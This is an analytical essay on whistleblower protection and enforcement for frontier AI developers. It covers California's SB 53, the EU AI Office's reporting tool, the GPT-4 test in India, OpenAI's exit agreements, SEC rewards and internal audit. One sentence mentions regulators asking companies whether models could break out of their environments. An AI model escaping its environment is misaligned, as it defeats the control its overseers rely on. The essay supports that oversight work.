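Protecting trade secrets and preventing misuse are reasonable grounds for controlling who receives a report. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could steal a rival's methods by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help people who wanted to misuse it. SB 53 already controls access by sending reports to officials and managers, so an evaluator who tells the Attorney General about a missing test reveals nothing to a competitor.

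A better argument for accepting reports of danger only from risk staff, which LawAI counts as an advantage of the act, is that they are best able to judge a risk. An office with few AI experts would therefore receive fewer mistaken warnings. That might justify leaving out an employee in the sales department, but hardly a contractor whom the company hired to look for those risks.

### Receiving and sorting reports

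The AI Office has described its procedure in the most detail. It opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can send a report and documents anonymously, in any EU language, through a secure inbox. Officials can use the same inbox to ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering. They would want to know how the person found out about the problem, whether anyone else saw it, and what record it should have left. Members of the public have a separate route, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires their name and contact details.

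According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all whistleblower reports and need the whistleblower's consent before passing identifying information to anyone outside. The office has promised to acknowledge a report within seven days. It then has 14 working days to decide whether it is the right authority, according to eucrim, and must normally give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI helped draft the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them, and it acknowledges that it could not verify how they work in practice.

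California's procedure is less detailed. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to the responsible agency. LawAI criticises the state for not requiring confidentiality for outside reports. This is slightly too harsh, because the statute that created the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. However, it does not require the same during the investigation that follows, when the company will most want to know who called.

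SB 53 also lets the Attorney General pass an insider's report to legislators, the governor, federal bodies or other state agencies. The office must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the risk of exposing the employee. The confidentiality provision in Illinois's act seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the error, and other exemptions might apply, but an employee worried about exposure would want the legislature to fix it before reporting.

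If the report describes a danger but no breach, the official also needs legal authority to act. LawAI doubted in early 2026 that the Attorney General had a clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation. Public nuisance law may be a partial answer, since it is the basis for one of the state's claims in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. But the state brought that claim after an attack, and it would be harder to persuade a judge to act on one employee's prediction.

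### From a lead to proof

An honest report can easily be mistaken, because the insider may not know about another team's test or a later change to the framework. Suppose developers make 1,000 release decisions, and 20 involve a serious breach. If insiders report half of the breaches, they make 10 correct reports. If they also wrongly report a breach in 2% of the 980 sound decisions, they make about 20 mistaken ones. Each report then has about a one-in-three chance of being right, which is easily enough to justify asking for the records but not to justify a fine.

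A second witness can make an official much more confident in a report. Suppose another employee has the same chances as the first of noticing a real breach and of wrongly suspecting one. Both would then report about 5 of the 20 breaches but fewer than one of the sound decisions, so an official with two matching reports could be about 93% confident that a breach occurred. This works only if the witnesses learned of the problem separately, because if the second heard about it from the first, their reports count as one.

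The company's own records are better evidence than a witness's account. In the EU, a company has the right to see the Commission's preliminary findings and respond before it is fined, and in an American court it can challenge the evidence against it. An official who relied on an insider's account might therefore have to choose between dropping the case and exposing the insider. But if the official uses the report only to decide which records to demand, the case can be based on server logs and signed approvals without involving the insider.

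An official's demand for records can reveal the source if it concerns a single test or meeting that only a few people knew about. If the official instead asks for every release approval since January and the matching test logs, the records will still show that the test is missing, and far more people could have prompted the request. The official should also ask the company for its own copy of any document the insider supplied and never show it the insider's copy, because companies can mark copies individually or check who opened a file.

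Asking several companies the same question at once is safer still. In August, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies whether models could break out of their environments. If a tip about one developer had prompted the question, that developer could not have known. An agency that sends such requests every few months can add a question based on a tip to the next round, much as a labour inspector can follow up a complaint during a routine visit.

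Waiting for the next round is risky if someone is likely to delete the logs or people are in danger. An official could first order the company to preserve a broad class of records, which reveals less than requesting a particular file. In an emergency, the official may have to ask a narrow question at once. The official should tell the insider beforehand, because the insider knows better how many colleagues had the same information.

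### What the reporter and the public hear back

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to run an anonymous internal channel and send a monthly update to anyone who uses it, but it does not require the Attorney General to reply to an insider. Ganz and Koch argue that without set deadlines people tend to assume that nothing will happen, which they call the main deterrent to whistleblowing. They recommend the EU's limits of seven days for acknowledging a report and three months for a substantive answer.

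Hardly anyone has published figures on how many reports arrive. AI CERTs, a certification company, found that the AI Office had released none by early 2026. It says the Commission's similar channel for digital markets received 20 reports in 2024. Even 20 would be plenty for the AI Office if a few came from people who had witnessed a breach.

California's Attorney General must publish a first yearly summary of insiders' reports on January 1, 2027. Only reports that covered employees make under SB 53's special rules have to be included. If an ordinary engineer reports a skipped test under the general law, the summary might leave that report out, so a count of zero would not mean that nobody had come forward. In Illinois, the required yearly report covers safety incidents and does not have to mention insiders' reports.

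### GPT-4 in India

The best-documented AI case began in late 2022, when Microsoft tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing search users in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models in advance. In a document that AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to October 2023, Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, and that certain levels of capability triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". That was about a year after the test in India, so an outsider in 2022 may not have known that the companies had committed to such reviews.

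Some evidence of the test was public early on. Fortune (2023) reported in February that users in India seemed to have come across the chatbot months before its launch. In response to questions that month, Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. Microsoft's statement gave the date when the tests had started, but not the model Indian users had been talking to two years later.

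OpenAI's own directors struggled to find out about the GPT-4 test in India. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that Tasha McCauley, then a board member, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had gone ahead without the safety board's approval. The incident was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he soon returned.

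The public learned of the allegation from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and soon afterwards said that the company had violated its internal safety protocols, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported. This was about a year and a half after the test. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had.

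Sworn evidence came only in 2026, when Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the safety board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents as the technology grew more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, but that comparison has no bearing on whether the board approved the Indian test.

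Together, Campbell's testimony, the directors' accounts and Microsoft's confirmation make the central facts fairly secure. It is less clear who was at fault. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded anyway. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

Today's laws would have been of limited help. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4 at about a fifth of SB 53's threshold. The model would exceed the EU's lower threshold, but a test in India would not have put it on the European market. If the same events happened now with a larger model, an employee who thought the risk was small, as Campbell did, could not plausibly report a catastrophic danger. Any employee in California could report a breach of the developer's framework if it required the joint review. But a partner's early test might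 not breach a framework that covered only the developer's own releases. SB 53 would not protect McCauley, who was a director rather than an employee, or Kokotajlo for talking to a newspaper.

A regulator could have checked the story without naming anyone. Bing's server logs would have shown which model answered users in India and when, and the safety board's files would have shown when it finished its review. No regulator appears to have asked for either record, but with both, an official could probably have settled in a day or two what took journalists, directors and a lawsuit more than three years.

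## Protecting and rewarding people who report

An employee who knows about a skipped safety test could save investigators months of work by telling them which records to request. At a frontier developer, reporting it could cost that employee more than a million dollars. Legislators can reduce this cost by punishing retaliation, or offset it with a reward. The United States has tried both for decades, mainly in workplace safety and finance, with mixed results.

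### The employee's choice

Suppose a report has a probability *a* of getting the problem fixed, which is worth *B* to the employee. There is a probability *q* that the company will work out who made the report and punish them, at a cost of *L* in pay, shares and career prospects. An employee who suffers this will recover *R* on average through the law. If *W* is the average reward for reporting, someone who weighed only these things would report when

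*a* × *B* + *W* > *q* × (*L* − *R*)

Anonymity lowers *q*, damages and reinstatement raise *R*, and a cash award raises *W*. A regulator can raise *a* by following up the reports it receives. Few people would calculate this explicitly, but these considerations do seem to matter. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that employees often don't know that reporting programmes exist, doubt that regulators will investigate, and fear retaliation.

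*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) examined what happened to up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets individuals sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. Over a third of the employees said their company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. One, five and ten years later, their incomes were 7% to 9% (about $6,000 a year) lower than similar colleagues' incomes. The average expected reward of $140,000 would cover that loss for more than 20 years.

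The income figures are rough because the researchers inferred them from the neighbourhoods where people lived. The share of people fired probably overstates the risk of raising a concern, since employees whose companies treated them well had less reason to sue. Rank-and-file staff suffered most of the financial losses, and managers lost little.

### When complaining becomes cheaper or riskier

If fear of losing their jobs keeps employees quiet, they should complain more when job loss costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits. Employees then filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and their facilities received more violations and penalties. At least some of the additional complaints were probably justified, although more visits would turn up more violations even if the complaints were no better than chance.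 The effect was strongest at companies with weak internal controls and poor employee relations, where retaliation was more likely, which supports the idea that fear had been keeping people quiet.

Better unemployment benefits would do little for staff at frontier developers. California has long capped them at $450 a week, less than a twentieth of what many AI engineers earn.

In *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, Grittner and Johnson (2020) studied how complaints to OSHA change when complaining becomes more dangerous. Between 2008 and 2013, American counties joined a federal programme called Secure Communities. Local agencies had to share the fingerprints of people they arrested with the immigration authorities, which raised the risk of deportation. Grittner and Johnson compared complaints before and after counties joined, in counties that joined earlier and later, and in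 industries with larger and smaller shares of Hispanic workers.

The programme reduced complaints by at least 18% in an industry whose local workforce was entirely Hispanic, compared with one that had no Hispanic workers. By the same comparison, serious injuries rose by 16% to 30%. Few workforces are entirely Hispanic, so the typical effect was smaller. The researchers also counted only complaints and injuries that led to an inspection. But the comparison rules out many other explanations. Local recessions, for example, could explain the results only if they particularly hurt industries that employed Hispanic workers, just as each county joined.

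The rise in injuries is the more important result here. A later version of the study, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021), concludes that employers most likely put less effort into safety because they expected fewer complaints. If AI developers respond the same way, protecting whistleblowers could improve compliance even if nobody reports anything, because a manager who thinks an engineer might report a skipped test has a reason to make sure the test is run.

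Immigration status may deter reporting at AI developers too. Many of their staff hold work visas sponsored by their employer, so they could have to leave the country if dismissed. Grittner and Johnson found that immigration enforcement had no effect on complaints or injuries at unionised workplaces, where the union can help workers complain anonymously.

### What an employee has to prove

An employee who sues for retaliation must connect the dismissal to the report, but the company has most of the evidence about why it acted. Under the strictest test, the employee must show that they would have kept the job if they had not reported. Under SB 53 and several federal laws, the employee only has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor, and the company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

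California law also presumes retaliation if a company dismisses or demotes someone within 90 days of their report, unless the company can show otherwise. An employee with no access to the managers' emails might win with only the dates as evidence if the company has no credible explanation.

Workers with a good case can lose it by missing a deadline. Those who complain about safety under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the federal law that OSHA enforces, have only 30 days to report retaliation. They also cannot sue the employer themselves under that act. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by the employers' law firm Conn Maciel Carey, explains that if OSHA's investigator finds retaliation, government lawyers decide whether to go to court.

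OSHA handles retaliation complaints under 24 other federal laws as well, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The figures OSHA published for the 2023 fiscal year show how these cases ended:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 23 | 0.6% |
| The parties settled | 868 | 24% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 2,154 | 59% |
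| The employee withdrew it | 562 | 15% |
| The employee took it to federal court | 42 | 1% |

The results for earlier years were similar. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA upheld about 1% of complaints. Of the 803 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, it upheld 9, and another 156 ended in a settlement.

Strong cases often settle, and OSHA also dismisses complaints that arrive late or fall outside the law, so these figures don't mean that 99% of the complaints were false. They also don't distinguish settlements with large payments from those with token ones. But an employee looking at them would see about a one-in-four chance of getting anything from OSHA's process.

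A case can also take years. Federal law gives OSHA 90 days to decide workplace safety cases, but in 2020 the Labor Department's inspector general put the average investigation at about nine months. Cases that go to a judge can last far longer. In October 2024, OSHA announced that a judge had ordered the railway company CSX to pay $453,000 and reinstate two employees who had raised safety concerns in 2017. Delays may well get worse, because OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey, while the number of new cases rose slightly to 3,352.

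### Shares that have not vested

Frontier developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar instruments, which employees receive in stages over several years. Employees who leave normally lose the shares they have not yet received, which are called unvested. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) gives the median engineer's pay at Anthropic as about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity, based on self-reported data.

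Suppose an engineer earns $560,000 a year, half in salary and half in shares that vest over four years. The company fires the engineer after one year, and the engineer takes another year to find a job with the same pay. If the share price has not changed, the engineer loses $560,000. A court award of double the lost salary, with nothing for the shares, would fully cover that loss.

If the share price had tripled before the dismissal, each year's unvested shares would be worth $840,000 instead of $280,000, while the new employer would still offer only $280,000. The engineer would lose about $2.2 million over the three remaining years, and the same award would cover a quarter of that. If the engineer thought there was a 30% chance of being found out and fired, and a 25% chance of then winning the award, reporting would have an expected cost of about $630,000.

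Courts may include unvested shares in damages, but the law is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which the court held that stock options were not wages. Reinstatement would solve much of the problem because the shares would start vesting again. But it would return the employee to managers who had wanted them gone, and the order might come years after the employee had started another job. A court order that kept the employee in their job during the case would be more useful.

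### Why anonymity is weak in a small team

If only half a dozen people know that a test was not run, reporting anonymously gives limited protection, even if officials word their requests for records broadly. A manager would remember who had argued for delaying the release and could check who had opened the test files.

Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation claim. To prove that they were fired for reporting, an employee usually has to show that the company knew or at least suspected they were the source, which the company can deny. An employee who plans to stay anonymous should therefore keep dated evidence of the report, perhaps with a lawyer, in case the company later identifies them.

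An employee who reports openly has a stronger legal case than one who reports anonymously, but gives up any chance of avoiding retaliation. Neither option is very attractive to someone with valuable unvested shares in a small team, which is one reason to consider paying people who report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later spoke publicly about the GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

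OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024 after journalists reported them. It released most former employees from the ban on criticism and told them it would not cancel their vested shares. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Even if that is true, a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

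A contract generally cannot legally stop someone from reporting a crime or a breach of the law to officials, but many employees don't know this or don't want to test it against a company with large legal resources. In finance, SEC Rule 21F-17 addresses this problem by forbidding anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of a contract without proving that it silenced anybody. A similar rule for AI would be easy to enforce, since officials could ask each developer for its standard employment and exit agreements.

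### Two disputed dismissals

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. Kim claims to have warned repeatedly that neglecting safety, particularly in the chatbot Grok, would lead xAI to break the law. The lawsuit alleges that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected safety measures that Elon Musk had expected the company to adopt (*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, Reuters, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). Ba then allegedly fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to company leaders.

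These are one side's claims, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters's requests for comment. The dismissal did not end Kim's career in the field, since Kim had become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, by the time of the lawsuit. The dismissal came before SB 53 took effect, and the suit accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law.

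The timing supports Kim's account but does not prove it. Ba might have decided on the dismissal weeks earlier for another reason, and if so, messages and personnel records from that summer would probably show it. Even if Kim won, the verdict would not necessarily establish that xAI had broken a safety commitment, because a whistleblower can be reasonable but mistaken. The case could still help outsiders check the company's conduct, since Kim's lawyers can ask for internal documents and question Ba under oath.

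In the second dispute, a senior safety executive at OpenAI was fired in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies discriminating. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but the public evidence does not show which account is right. California's 90-day presumption could help her if she reported what she reasonably believed was a breach of the law, but a disagreement over whether a product was wise might not qualify.

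### Paying for information

The SEC runs the best-known American reward programme. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Lawbreakers' penalties fund the awards. People can stay anonymous if a lawyer represents them.

The totals vary widely from year to year. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), and those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

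| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600m | 68 | $8.8m |
| 2024 | $255m | 47 | $5.4m |
| 2025 | $60m | 48 | $1.25m |
| 2026 | $158m | 65 | $2.4m |

The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. Wang found that by early August, three people had received nearly 90% of the SEC's awards for the 2026 fiscal year, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Future awards depend on how many cases the SEC brings. It brought 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

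There is reasonable evidence that rewards work. In their study of how corporate frauds came to light, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In a 2022 study of the SEC's programme, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly subject to whistleblower rewards with companies already subject to them under state laws, and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

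One objection to rewards is that they attract weak claims, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives some support for this. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Even without those 12,000, there were about 300 tips for every award, although most awards relate to tips from earlier years. The SEC also refused awards to 275 people and permanently barred five for repeated baseless claims.

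But a refused award does not mean the tip was worthless, since the person may have sent it too late or told investigators something they already knew. A better test is whether stronger rewards lead to worse cases. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested this in another study (2021), using differences in how generously American appeals courts interpreted the False Claims Act. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Higher rewards therefore seem to have brought in more good cases without lowering the average quality.

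Companies also object that rewards encourage staff to bypass internal channels. The SEC tries to prevent this by increasing awards for people who report internally first, though it doesn't require them to. It can also reduce an award if someone interferes with the company's internal system, but it didn't do so in 2025. In earlier reports, it said about three-quarters of the employees who received awards had raised their concerns internally or knew that their managers were aware of the problem. These figures cover only people who received awards, so they can't show how many others went straight to the SEC.

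Retaliation law may do more than the rewards to push people to report outside their company. The statute that created the SEC's awards also protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on other laws.

A percentage reward would not work well under the American AI laws because their fines are too small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000, less than half the expected cost in the earlier example. A 10% share of the largest possible EU fine could be tens of millions of dollars, far more than most people would need. A fixed award, linked to what the employee stood to lose, would suit AI better. The regulator should also pay less to people who delay reporting,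 as the SEC did in eight cases in 2025, because a report about an unsafe model is most useful before the model's release.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. It would be the first federal law specifically protecting people who report dangers at AI companies. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If Congress doesn't pass the whistleblower bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

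The bill would protect people who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief that they were right. They would have at least six years to bring a retaliation claim, and the company could not use an arbitration clause to keep it out of court. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want several changes:

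| Issue | The bill | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Employee shows the report was a contributing factor | Also presume retaliation for 90 days after a report |
| Compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages | State that back pay includes equity |
| Job during the case | No protection until the employee wins | Allow an early court order |
| Silencing contracts | Company cannot enforce them against a protected report | Ban terms that discourage reports |
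| Work visas | No specific protection | Treat withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation; allow the worker to stay temporarily |
| Punishment | None beyond compensating the employee | Fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue; criminal penalties for individuals |
| Breaches of state law | Not covered | Cover state laws on AI |
| Going public | Not covered | Protect it if official channels fail or would be futile, or if danger is imminent |

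The gap on state law matters most for checking safety frameworks because SB 53 is a state law. The federal bill would not help an engineer who reported a skipped test unless skipping it also broke a federal law or created a substantial and specific danger. In the case of a danger, the bill refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond", and Gitau and colleagues worry that a company could defeat a claim by pointing to almost any response, however superficial.

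Some of the amendments have drawbacks. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a report and gain 90 days of stronger protection. The company could overcome the presumption with earlier performance reviews, but a small company might have few. Protecting people who go public could also lead to the release of details that help someone misuse a model. Gitau and colleagues would exclude only classified information, so their proposal probably needs a further exception for dangerous technical details.

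The bill does not include a cash award. It would also send retaliation complaints first to the Labor Department, where OSHA already has more cases and fewer investigators than in 2023. The department has proposed moving 38 of OSHA's 114 whistleblower staff to a new civil rights office, which would handle cases under every law except the workplace safety act. If Congress passed the bill, that office would presumably get the AI cases, and its investigators would have to judge whether a company had fired an engineer for poor work or for objecting to a release.

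## Safety committees, internal audit and company hotlines

An employee who discovers a skipped test will usually tell a manager before thinking of going to an official. The outcome then depends on the company's internal controls, which are its own checks that staff follow its procedures. Good internal controls can catch a breach within hours, while an outside auditor might not arrive for a year. These controls also produce most of the records that an inspector or auditor would later want to see.

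### Six checks and the evidence they leave

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before release, whether each model can help someone make biological weapons. The company can name one employee who is responsible for getting the test done. Before the release, that employee and a senior executive sign a statement that the test is finished and they have read the results. Software can block the release until both have signed.

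Internal auditors then compare a sample of these signatures with the test logs. They are employees, so they know the company well and can see almost everything, but their careers may depend on the managers they check. To reduce that dependence, companies usually have the head of internal audit report to the board, which also decides whether that person keeps the job. Few frontier developers describe such an arrangement. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Some companies may have auditors they did not mention.

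A board committee can overrule executives if it hears about a problem. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board minutes did not show that the directors had discussed them. This omission was evidence that the board had no system for overseeing food safety.

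| Internal check | What an inspector could ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Dated list of owners; the owner's messages about the test | The owner may have had no power to delay a release |
| Sign-off before release | The approval, its edit history and the test log | An executive may sign without reading the results |
| Internal audit | Audit plan, findings, managers' replies, dates of fixes | Managers may keep auditors away from sensitive subjects |
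| Board committee | Papers, minutes and votes | Members may see only what executives send them |
| Anonymous hotline | Log of cases, dates and outcomes | Staff may not trust it enough to use it |
| Published admission of a breach | The internal investigation behind it | The company may admit small breaches and omit large ones |

Legal privilege can keep some of this evidence from inspectors. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. A company might therefore refuse to give an inspector its lawyers' interview notes, but the inspector could still ask the same employees what happened and demand the server logs.

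### How committees improved safety in Bangladesh

After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, Bangladesh required larger factories to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Each committee had to meet, keep minutes and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. The government barely enforced the rule, and many committees existed only on paper.

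Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested the effects of enforcing the safety committee rule. A group of 29 clothing buyers, including Walmart and Gap, enforced it at 41 randomly chosen factories and delayed enforcement at 43 others. Each committee in the first group wrote a six-month plan, which several managers and the committee's president and vice president signed. The factory then had to send evidence within two or three days of each required activity, which the buyers checked by phone, by email and in visits, some of them unannounced. The buyers could stop buying from a factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence. This threat was credible because the group suspended 179 suppliers during its five and a half years.

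Compliance rose by 0.22 standard deviations, mainly because committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, and both gains are small. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15%, while the number of injuries in the factories' official registers rose slightly. Boudreau attributes the rise to workers reporting more minor injuries. Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably fall. A few months after the intensive checks ended, compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

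Most of the improvement was in well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Enforcement may therefore have the least effect at the companies regulators worry about most.

The clothing buyers' method would suit AI developers because it produces evidence soon after the events. A developer could send an outside body the test log and signed approval within three days of each release decision. Large business customers could require this in their contracts, much as the clothing buyers did, even where the law does not.

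Boudreau also found that the committees worked mainly by improving communication between workers and managers. The safety bodies at frontier developers appear to have no members elected by staff. An elected researcher on a release committee could pass on colleagues' concerns without revealing who had raised them.

### When companies police themselves

Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has let companies avoid the punitive part of a fine if they find a violation through their own checks, disclose it promptly and fix it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that came forward and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less, and the results suggest that this was justified.

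In an earlier draft, Toffel and Short (2008) found that the improvement came from facilities with clean records, which had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution after they joined. Facilities with poor records showed no such gain. They argue that a promise helps a regulator identify good companies only if bad companies find it too burdensome to imitate. Signing up to a code of conduct is very little burden, whereas admitting a violation invites a fine and further questions.

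Even so, companies may disclose only what is safe to disclose. The violations they reported under the programme seem to have been relatively minor, and they involved paperwork more often than the violations inspectors found.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had poor records. The study did not assign inspections at random, so other differences between the companies could explain some of these results.

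Frontier developers meet only one of these conditions. They made their first safety promises voluntarily, but no American official regularly inspects whether they keep them. If the pattern from air pollution holds for AI, developers with strong safety cultures will keep their promises even without inspections, but the others often won't.

### What happened when OSHA stopped looking

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs show how a regulator can rely too heavily on a company's own system. Since 1982, workplaces with exemplary safety management and low injury rates have been able to join and be exempted from routine inspections. OSHA still investigates deaths and complaints at these workplaces, and it reviews those at the programme's highest level every three to five years.

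GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the files of 30 participating sites where someone had died between January 2003 and August 2008. None of the files recorded how the programme's staff had responded, according to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Inspectors had found seven serious violations at one site. GAO concluded that some sites had stayed in the programme when they no longer qualified.

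Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported that 13% of participants had above-average injury rates or had been cited for violations. Most of those participants kept their exemption for up to six more years. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the auditors also compared a selection of reported injury rates with the original records and found that 60% were off by more than half. The selection was not random, so the overall error rate could be lower. OSHA replied that most participants were exemplary. That is consistent with the 13% figure, but OSHA had not properly checked the numbers it was relying on.

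OSHA also lacked information about contractors. One site reported that 1,478 contract workers had worked more than two million hours, but did not name their employers. After auditors asked, OSHA obtained a list of 97 contractors. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2017) explained that without such names, OSHA could not reliably connect a contractor's death to the site where it happened. AI developers also use contractors for testing, so their internal records should cover this work.

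GAO found that OSHA had never properly measured the programme's effect on injuries, so none of this proves that the programme made workplaces more dangerous. But an AI regulator that wants to reward a developer for good internal controls should probably shorten inspections rather than drop them.

### Why a quiet hotline may be a bad sign

A rise in hotline reports could mean that a company has more problems or that staff are more willing to report them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

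Companies that used their internal reporting systems one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements, according to a draft summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Outside regulators did not receive more reports about them. The hotline may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. But the results contradict the idea that a busy hotline is a sign of a badly behaved company.

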